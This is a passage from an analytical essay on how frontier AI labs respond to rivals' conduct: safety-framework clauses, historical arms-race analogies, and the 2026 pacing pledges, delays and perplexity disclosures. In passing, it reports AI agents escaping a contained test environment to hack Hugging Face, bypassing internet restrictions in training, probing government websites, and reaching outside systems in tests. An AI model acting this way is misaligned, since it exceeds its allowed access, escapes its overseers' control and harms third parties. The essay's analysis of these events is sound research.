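In the cases so far, executives decided how to respond after the news arrived. Several labs have also written down in advance how a rival's conduct could change their own safety measures.

The oldest such rule favours restraint. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which the company quotes in the system card, promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In 2016, Musk put DeepMind's chances far below that. OpenAI would have to judge both how close the rival was and whether its values were acceptable, and a company that was losing would have a strong incentive to find fault with the winner's values.

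More recent rules mostly work the other way. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. 80,000 Hours sums up the policy as permission to cut corners when someone else does, which leaves out these conditions.

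The last condition matters because, without it, two labs could each drop to the other's level, and any mistake about a rival would pull both down. If both labs had OpenAI's rule and accurate information, they couldn't both use it against each other at once, because only one can have the stronger safeguards. The rule still depends on knowing how good a rival's safeguards are, and those are much harder to see from outside than its benchmark scores.

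In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. When version 3.0 came out in February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had given up its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

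The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, reserves its strictest category for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model might fall outside that category if a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe.

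| Rule | What the lab would have to learn | What the rule then allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A safety-conscious rival will probably build AGI within two years | Stop competing and help |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Relax its own requirements, within limits |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Its lead is not significant | Continue despite inadequate safeguards |
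| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Other developers are not adopting similar measures | Adopt fewer itself |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework | Other models already enable the same harm | Treat its own model as less critical |

These documents are direct evidence that labs expect news about rivals to change what they do. They don't show that any lab has acted on them in response to such news. Labs may also have written them to be honest, since a lab that promised to hold back whatever its rivals did might break that promise under pressure.

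Anthropic's rule depends on information about how close its rivals are, which is especially easy to distort. If a trailing lab's boasts to investors persuaded Anthropic that its lead wasn't significant, the rule would not require the company to pause. However, the rule commits a lab with a comfortable lead to more caution than a lab in a close race. Pacing, as described in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also relies on the leader to wait.

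### Why release dates alone prove little

The public release dates of labs' models are often close together, but this alone doesn't show that the labs are reacting to each other. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4, Anthropic opened Claude to customers and Google announced that developers could use its PaLM model, but none of them had built these products in response to the others' announcements that day.

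Labs that ignored one another would also produce clusters of releases. Suppose a lab has four rivals, and each releases six notable models a year at random times. There is a 37% chance that at least one rival will release a model within a week after a launch by the lab, and a 60% chance that one will do so within a week before or after it.

Real releases are not random, but many of their causes have nothing to do with rivalry. Labs buy the same new generation of chips, learn the same published techniques and prepare for the same conferences. Some reactions to a rival also do little to speed up the race. For example, a lab can hold a finished model for a few days and launch it on the morning of a rival's announcement to take some of the attention. The release dates would then show a strong response, even though the lab had trained and tested the model exactly as it would have otherwise.

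An event study could separate these explanations. The method comes from finance, where researchers compare a share price after some news with the price they would have expected without it. For AI labs, the equivalent would be to record each model's planned launch date before a rival's release and compare it with the actual date. Let $A$ be the actual date and $P$ the planned one, so that $A-P$ is the delay in days. The effect of a surprise is then

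$$\beta = \text{average}(A-P \mid \text{surprise}) - \text{average}(A-P \mid \text{no surprise}).$$

A negative $\beta$ would mean that surprising news from rivals brought launches forward. The news has to be surprising because, as with AlphaGo, a lab may have adjusted to an expected advance months before it arrived. Researchers could measure surprise by asking forecasters beforehand when a rival's next model would appear and how well it would score. They would also have to check whether labs had begun moving their launch dates before the news came out, which would suggest a leak or a shared cause. They would need to record days of safety testing as well as launch dates, since a lab could launch earlier by working longer hours rather than by cutting tests.

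The number of launches limits what such a study could find. If actual dates typically differ from planned ones by 30 days, researchers would need about 140 launches after a surprise and another 140 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-day effect at the usual 5% significance level. For a 30-day effect, 16 of each would be enough. A reaction as large as the one Pichai described would be fairly easy to find, but a rush of a few days, the kind people suspected after R1, would be nearly impossible to distinguish from ordinary delays.

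The harder problem is getting the planned dates, which labs rarely publish and often change. OpenAI's promise to release o3-mini by the end of January is useful because OpenAI made it publicly before R1 appeared. Labs could give their schedules in confidence to an outside evaluator, who could publish only the average shift in release dates. That would reveal little about any one lab's plans, but it would show whether a rival's launch makes the others hurry.

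## What earlier research and arms races show

Other fields keep the kind of records a study of AI labs would need. Drug companies announce when they abandon a project, patent offices record the day an application becomes public, and biologists deposit protein structures in a database that scores them for quality. Some of these fields also offer comparison groups, such as scientists who do the same work with little reason to race. Arms races between states have no comparison groups, but governments have opened many of their archives, so historians can compare what leaders believed about a rival with what the rival was doing.

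### Scientists who fear coming second

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, get more credit for a structure if they publish it first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams beaten to publication receive 21% fewer citations. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), they ask whether the fear of losing makes teams hurry.

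They studied 20,434 proteins, using the first structure deposited for each. They used facts known beforehand, such as the organism a protein comes from, to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. Proteins ranked near the top by predicted citations were over 60% more likely to end up in a race between teams than those near the bottom. Teams also finished the structures of these high-ranked proteins about two and a half months sooner, on projects that otherwise took nearly two years, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

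To check whether important proteins are simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Quality fell with importance in these groups too, but less steeply. The difference between these groups and other teams suggests that competition made scientists finish the important proteins over four months sooner, with quality 0.4 standard deviations lower.

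This comparison measures the effect of competition, not of information. Biologists can't see one another's progress, so a team reacts to its guess about whether it has a rival. That guess seems to matter more than whether a rival exists. Teams that turned out to be in a race had finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were no worse. Hill and Stein argue that this is because actual races are a poor measure of the threat scientists perceived. They may be right, but their conclusion about quality then rests on indirect comparisons.

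A survey of 309 structural biologists directly tested the effect of believing that a rival is working on the same project. Each respondent was asked to imagine a project and told, at random, that the chance of another team working on it was either below 10% or above 90%. Those told a rival was unlikely said they would take 17 months, and those told one was likely said 11. But the second group scored only 3.4% lower on an index of six quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. Perhaps respondents didn't like to admit that they would skip checks. They might also save time by putting other projects aside. The survey isolates the effect of the belief, but only on what people say they would do.

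Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again, at a cost of roughly $120,000 each. An AI lab that rushes to release a dangerous model may not be able to correct the mistake afterward.

### When a rival's drug fails

When a drug company hears that a competitor has given up, it knows it has one fewer rival, but also that its own drug may have the same flaw. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) separates these effects by following 10,639 projects, each testing one drug for one disease, through phase II trials. These trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works. The paper compares projects whose competitors had failed in the previous two quarters with similar projects that had received no such news.

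| Competitor's failed drug | Change in the rate at which firms dropped their own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological target | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same biological target | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different biological target | No clear change |

In a well-known case, a cancer drug made by Incyte failed in 2018. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of a similar drug, citing that failure, and Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another. But most firms continue their projects after a competitor fails. Companies dropped about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so even if a competitor's failure doubled that rate, more than 97% of projects would continue.

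Krieger knows when each piece of news came out, and the timing is fairly good evidence that firms reacted to it. He found no rise in closures during the three quarters before the news, and for drugs with the same disease and target the increase came entirely in the six months after it. This makes it less likely that drugs with the same target were failing at about the same time for the same reason, without either firm learning from the other.

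The first row of the table resembles a lab learning that a training method its rivals also use is dangerous or doesn't work. A rival pausing out of caution is more like the last row, because it leaves the market without showing that anyone else's product is flawed. On average, firms didn't react to such exits. In the less crowded half of markets, though, they became more likely to continue, presumably because they had more to gain. There are only a few frontier labs, so a pause by one could also make the others more likely to continue, unless it convinced them of a danger they shared.

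### Publishing rivals' inventions sooner

American law used to let inventors keep a patent application secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. A new law made most applications filed from 29 November 2000 public after 18 months. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate in *Patent Publication and Innovation* that this brought publication forward by about a year and a half.

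The 2022 working paper by Hegde and colleagues, which estimated the change at two years, compares 316,563 American patents with European patents on the same inventions. Europe had always published after 18 months, so the European versions show what would have happened without the new law. Over ten years, the American versions gained 14.7% more citations relative to the European ones. The most similar inventions became slightly less alike, while loosely related ones became more alike. Inventors seem to have used the earlier publication to avoid duplicating rivals' work and to build on it instead.

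Firms in fields where the law brought publication forward by an extra 16 months raised their research spending by about 4%. This estimate compares firms in different fields, so it is less reliable than the comparison of twin patents.

The law affected when companies learned about rivals' work but not how many rivals they had, so the study isolates the effect of information. But a patent application reveals both who is working on an invention and how it works, and Hegde and colleagues can't separate their effects. If AI labs published their methods, rivals could copy them and go faster. Publishing only the results of safety tests would give rivals much less help. Disclosure can also lead to deals. According to *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, the same law led biomedical companies to license inventions about ten months sooner.

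### Drug firms that didn't follow each other

Patent-race theories suggest that a firm's research spending responds to its rivals' spending. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, examined this using internal data on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies and found little sign that firms' investment simply followed that of their rivals.

Their data can't isolate the effect of information, because spending figures don't show what a firm knew about its rivals or when it found out. The weak link is still more informative than a strong one would have been, because drug firms' investments, like AI labs' release dates, can move together for shared reasons, such as new science that makes a disease easier to treat. If investments hardly move together despite these shared causes, firms probably aren't reacting strongly to each other's spending.

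### The German bomb

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The letter mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official worked at an institute in Berlin that was repeating American uranium experiments. These were reasons to worry, but they didn't show that Germany was building a bomb.

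In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, argued that Britain should start work on an atomic bomb even without proof that Germany was building one. They reasoned that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon and that the best defence was to threaten retaliation with another, so Britain should start even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. Even a small chance that a rival is racing can justify a race when losing would be that bad.

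Fear of Germany also affected how the Americans spent their money. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the leaders of the American effort, wrote that the Germans might be ahead by as much as a year. He argued that the Americans should therefore develop several ways of making bomb material at once, since dropping any of them might mean dropping the fastest.

About a month later, German officials and physicists discussed a bomb and concluded that it was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war. Germany continued a small reactor research programme. The Americans didn't know this, because from outside they couldn't easily distinguish an abandoned bomb programme from a secret one.

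In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb effort, didn't slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, left late that year after he learned that the Germans had given up. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. In an essay published in 1985, he recalled that the most common reason others gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

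The belief about Germany explains why the project began much better than why it continued. Secrecy may have kept most people on the project from hearing the finding, but everyone knew when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the scientists still tested the bomb ten weeks later. Some of them did petition against using it on Japan without warning. By then the project had purposes that didn't depend on Germany. Its leaders had discussed a Japanese target as early as 1943, and they had spent close to two billion dollars.

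### The missile gap

In the second half of 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years.

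The agencies later lowered their predictions but didn't agree. In August 1960 the CIA expected about 150 Soviet missiles by the middle of 1961. The Air Force, which wanted many more missiles of its own, expected 200, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected 50. President Eisenhower doubted that the United States was falling behind, partly because secret U-2 spy flights had found few missile sites. He wouldn't reveal what they had found, so voters heard mainly about Sputnik and Soviet boasts. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on the claim that there was a "missile gap".

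Satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in intercontinental ballistic missiles. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for these missiles. Historians now usually put the number at about four.

Kennedy's government had already sped up its missile programmes, and it kept expanding them after the correction, eventually settling on 1,000 Minuteman missiles besides those on submarines. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He explained that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and the United States had to insure against that. The photographs had corrected beliefs about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not about how many it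 would build. McNamara was also defending his own decision, and historians point to pressure from Congress and from the Air Force, which had asked for far more missiles.

Exposing the bluff had its own risks. In October 1961 a senior American official said publicly that the United States had the stronger force. A year later Khrushchev was installing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. American expansion was probably one reason, so a mistaken belief may have helped create the threat Americans had feared.

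These two cases are famous because the estimates were too high, so they don't show that rivals are usually weaker than they seem. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

### How far these lessons apply to AI labs

Lab leaders may well hurry because of a guess about a rival, as biologists do. Labs compete for far more than the citations those biologists were after, but they also have customers who may leave if a product fails, which gives them a reason for care that biologists don't have. The effect sizes in these studies are therefore a poor guide to what labs would do.

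Frontier labs are few enough to follow each other, and they sell what they build, so they are unlikely to repeat the mistake of 1942 and race against a company that has given up. They could more easily repeat the mistake of the missile gap, because a lab can know that a rival exists and still misjudge how far ahead it is or what it plans to do next.

AI labs also work on a shorter cycle. Americans took about four years to find out that the missile gap was false, whereas a lab that overrates a rival may find out at the rival's next release. But if the lab has already ordered chips and data centres because of the mistake, it will still have them and may keep using them to race. Short cycles would also weaken a rule like the one for patents, because after 18 months a lab would be reading about models that its rival had already replaced.

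AI researchers often change employers, whereas physicists couldn't move between Los Alamos and the German programme during the war. Because these researchers know something about their former employers' work, a wholly imaginary lead is less likely to go unchallenged. They can also quit if they learn that the lead isn't real. Rotblat's departure made no difference to the Manhattan Project, but an AI lab that kept racing after it no longer had a reason to could lose enough people to slow it down.

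Government involvement could help or hurt. A state can use satellites to watch data centres being built, which would help it judge a foreign rival's capacity, though not its intentions. But it may keep what it learns secret, as Eisenhower did, and it may want AI for purposes unrelated to the original rival. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that if the American government took over AGI development, the project should track adversaries' progress, stay willing to stop rushing, and pause at formal checkpoints until its staff can show that the next stage is safe.

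Neither the Manhattan Project nor the missile programme required anyone to reconsider when the estimate of the rival was corrected. A lab could write such a requirement into its plans by specifying what good news about rivals would oblige it to slow down. Most of the labs' current rules about rivals instead describe when bad news would let them take less care.

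## Calls for restraint from 2023 to 2026 and what labs did afterwards

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and many well-known computer scientists signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter. In May OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that labs could agree to limit how much capability grew each year. Google announced the same month that it was training Gemini, its next large model. In July Musk launched his own lab, xAI. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*.

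In October 2025 the same institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Two weeks later Microsoft announced a superintelligence team, and within a month of the statement Google had released Gemini 3. Both companies must have been preparing these moves before the statement, so the timing is weak evidence of how they reacted to it. But the heads of the leading labs had again not signed, so neither appeal gave a lab much reason to expect its rivals to stop.

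### When the labs began to ask for it themselves

In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile essay by a software developer, dismisses this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival would always refuse. The Decoder reported that by the middle of the year OpenAI was also arguing for an international body that could slow AI development.

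In July, 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a vice-president for AI safety at Google.

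John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Unlike private conversations, a public list of names could do this across rival labs. The employees made it common knowledge that they wanted the option of slowing down, but they hadn't committed their companies to using it.

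The same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin names the attack as one reason AI risk became a mainstream subject. Martin also cites attempts to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons, and a growing number of warnings from scientists.

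On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps, which he summarises in its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

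Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*), and OpenAI matched the pledge on evaluators. Martin notes that the leaders of Google and xAI also agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. At the end of the month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but they didn't agree on a slower pace. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

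The pledge on embedded evaluators is the easiest to check of everything the labs said in September. Both companies have let evaluators in, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reports that the evaluators aren't getting the full access the labs promised, because the labs have intellectual property to hide. Both companies had started letting outsiders in before the essay. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, began work inside Anthropic on 12 August, a month before the essay, and METR had already helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. The September exchange may have turned an existing practice into a public promise, which is harder to drop.

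METR's work at Anthropic also had the side effect of giving rivals information about the company's pace. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, says METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A rival could take the estimate as a reason for caution or as a sign that Anthropic was pulling ahead.

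### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei published his sequel and revealed that Anthropic had slowed down on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy). Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

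He also announced that Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until the company was better at detecting misuse. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

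Outsiders can't check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. A reader on LessWrong, where StanislavKrym posted the passage, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. The event study described earlier needs a date that a lab announced in advance, but Anthropic disclosed its planned date only after abandoning it.

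The best evidence that a lab changed its behavior is Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said in the filing, made public on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported. Even Tech Trenches accepts that there was a delay, because false statements in a prospectus can be very expensive.

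Anthropic was less idealistic with investors than in the essay. It warned them that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It also told them that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In an earlier post, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the whole filing to mean that Anthropic won't pace the frontier alone and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. A rival trying to predict Anthropic's next move should probably give the prospectus more weight than the essay.

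What Anthropic asked of Congress in private also differed from what it asked for in public. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. Six weeks later Amodei called for a power to block models that passed capability thresholds without better safeguards. Tech Trenches treats the private draft as Anthropic's real position. Anthropic may also have changed its mind, since one of its policy staff had said within days of the leak that the company would revise part of the draft.

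It is also unclear how far the delay sets Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, it has given up about half of it. If METR is right about the speed-up, six weeks of Anthropic's current progress would have taken it three months a year ago. But according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report that covers the essay's footnotes, Amodei added that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost progress. He also wrote that Anthropic was moving more than 100 specialists to security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. If they stay there, that could slow its capabilities research for longer than the delay does.

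A lab determined to race would also want to protect its best model from theft, so the delay for security doesn't clearly show restraint. The delay to improve alignment is better evidence, but Hindustan Times mentions only security in its account of the S-1.

### The calendar and the share price

Critics have noticed how close Anthropic's warnings came to its business milestones.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
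|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay |
| 22 September | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Published its S-1, disclosing the delay |
| 9 November | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Listed on the stock market, raising $81 billion |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay |

Tech Trenches argues that expressions of fear about AI repeatedly coincide with fundraising, but admits that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate. The coincidence is weak evidence of intent, because 86% of days between 12 September and 30 November fell within eleven days of one of the four business events in the table. An essay published on a random date in that period would probably have looked suspicious too.

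The new products are also consistent with the delay. Their pretraining was presumably over before November, and postponing the next model's pretraining would reduce Anthropic's sales only once that model was late. Anthropic therefore hasn't yet lost most of the sales it would lose from the delay.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on 30 November, the day of the second essay, but much of the rise probably had nothing to do with the essay. Traders usually react to news within minutes, whereas the shares were up about 7% in the morning and 11% by one o'clock. Funds that track MSCI's stock indexes also had to buy the shares at the close that day. The price was already volatile. Profile reports that the shares sold for $83 at the listing, rose by more than a third on the first day and had fallen to $73.85 by 25 November. They then gained about 24% before trading opened on the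 30th. The rise is also weak evidence that investors liked the delay or didn't mind it, because they had known since 26 October that pretraining was more than a month late.

### The number that OpenAI published

OpenAI's signal differed because it gave rivals a measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's internal record of how well its models predict text. He proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on this measure and stay below each one until they could monitor and understand their models well enough to go on.

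A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$ to the tokens that actually come next, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

A lower number means better predictions. The last column below converts Pachocki's figures into the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean, assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is usual).

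| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Most tokens are easy to predict, so even a small improvement in the average may mean that the model gets many more of the hard ones right. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which number, and Pachocki doesn't know what will appear at the next one.

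Labs normally keep such figures secret. Pachocki wanted to make pacing easier by publishing them, but he acknowledged that doing so also gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Competitors could see that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then improved steeply in 2026. According to thezvi, the chart also includes an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2.

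The flat stretch before GPT-5.2 shows the measure's main weakness. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, mostly because they learned to reason step by step, which doesn't reduce perplexity. A lab that agreed to a perplexity limit could stop improving its pretraining and keep racing by other means.

Comparing labs is harder still, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one lab splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and its model scores 0.8 nats per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and its model scores 1.0. Both models predict the whole file equally well, because $250\times0.8=200\times1.0$, even though the second score looks much worse. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score of 0.2 nats, or about 0.29 bits, per byte.

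There is still the problem of what text to test models on. OpenAI measured its models on a snapshot of its own code, which rivals can't see. A model also does better on text that resembles its training data, and labs train on different mixtures. Every lab could use a public test set, but some might train on it, deliberately or not, and inflate their scores. Under a binding limit, labs would instead be tempted to make a model look worse than it is.

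Microsoft avoided these difficulties because it has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokens. Within days its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a score of 0.819 for a Microsoft model, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the clearest case in these months of one lab's disclosure leading to another's. Microsoft gave up little by disclosing the score, and it got to announce that it was in the same range as OpenAI.

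Anthropic hadn't published a comparable figure by the end of November. thezvi urged it to publish one, but noted that securities law makes new disclosures risky for a company that has just listed, at least until a quiet period ends on 14 December. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that some at Google DeepMind replied that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

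On 30 November, within a few hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained why they wanted a shared measure. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". As an example, they cited a pause in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models at what they called a real competitive cost.

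If that account is right, OpenAI paused for some reason other than expecting its rivals to pause too. The stag hunt model would predict such a pause only if the danger was so great that OpenAI would have stopped whatever its rivals did, or if the pause was too short for OpenAI to fall far behind.

### Other reasons for slowing down

OpenAI's September pause came less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay, but also within days of an accident. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run had bypassed restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either explanation is more convincing than the essay, especially since OpenAI had also paused some training after the Hugging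 Face attack, before Amodei's first essay. OpenAI also may not have been entirely free to choose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company, notes that state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about this kind of safety decision.

The incidents explain only part of what OpenAI did that autumn. Brockman said the company had put a quarter of its production engineering projects on hold during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. That pause fits a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Publishing the perplexity record did not make OpenAI's systems more secure, so that decision is better explained by a wish to coordinate and by politics. Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* describes the proposal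 as coming just as the country prepared for a new debate over AI regulation. A company that expects a law may want the law to use a measure the company already tracks.

Anthropic's delay has more possible causes. Amodei ruled out an incident, but four of the company's models had reached outside computer systems during security tests, so it knew its precautions could fail. Anthropic was also about to sell $81 billion of shares, which gave it an unusually strong reason to avoid a theft or an accident. Regulation may also have influenced its decision to hold back new releases. By July the White House was already running what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes as an involuntary preapproval system for frontier models.

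A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested another cause. Anthropic and OpenAI may have become less afraid that China would catch up, because they had made it harder for Chinese labs to learn from their models and had begun to speed up their own research with AI. If so, restraint looked less risky to them because their beliefs about their rivals' speed had changed. This is only a guess, but a lab's internal forecasts could confirm it.

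The two posts of 30 November probably weren't reactions to each other. OpenAI published its post on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, and Altman had already said on 19 November that labs needed shared standards because they didn't know enough about each other's practices. Amodei's delay had begun at least five weeks earlier.

### What the other labs did

Google agreed with Amodei in September. It then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. The article also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Google may still have slowed the training of later models, but its rivals would see no sign of it.

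Musk endorsed the essay too, but neither his endorsement nor the accord committed xAI to a slower schedule. Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic and implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed a model of its own, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A postponed release alone is therefore poor evidence that a lab wants to coordinate, since Meta postponed one despite seeing the least need for coordination among the labs.

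Chinese labs had given American labs reason to worry about competition that summer. In June a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai told Musk that China would match Anthropic's powerful Mythos model by the end of the year. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* said the model made everyone in American AI "a little bit afraid". China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave little sign of favouring a pause. In a speech the same week, he reaffirmed the country's commitment to open-source AI, according to the Sinica Podcast.

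### Whether China would slow down too

According to an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, the effect of an American slowdown on Chinese AI would depend on what Chinese labs gain from following closely behind, which the article compares to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. Chinese labs can train on the outputs of American models, buy older training data cheaply, and copy methods that others have already paid to test.

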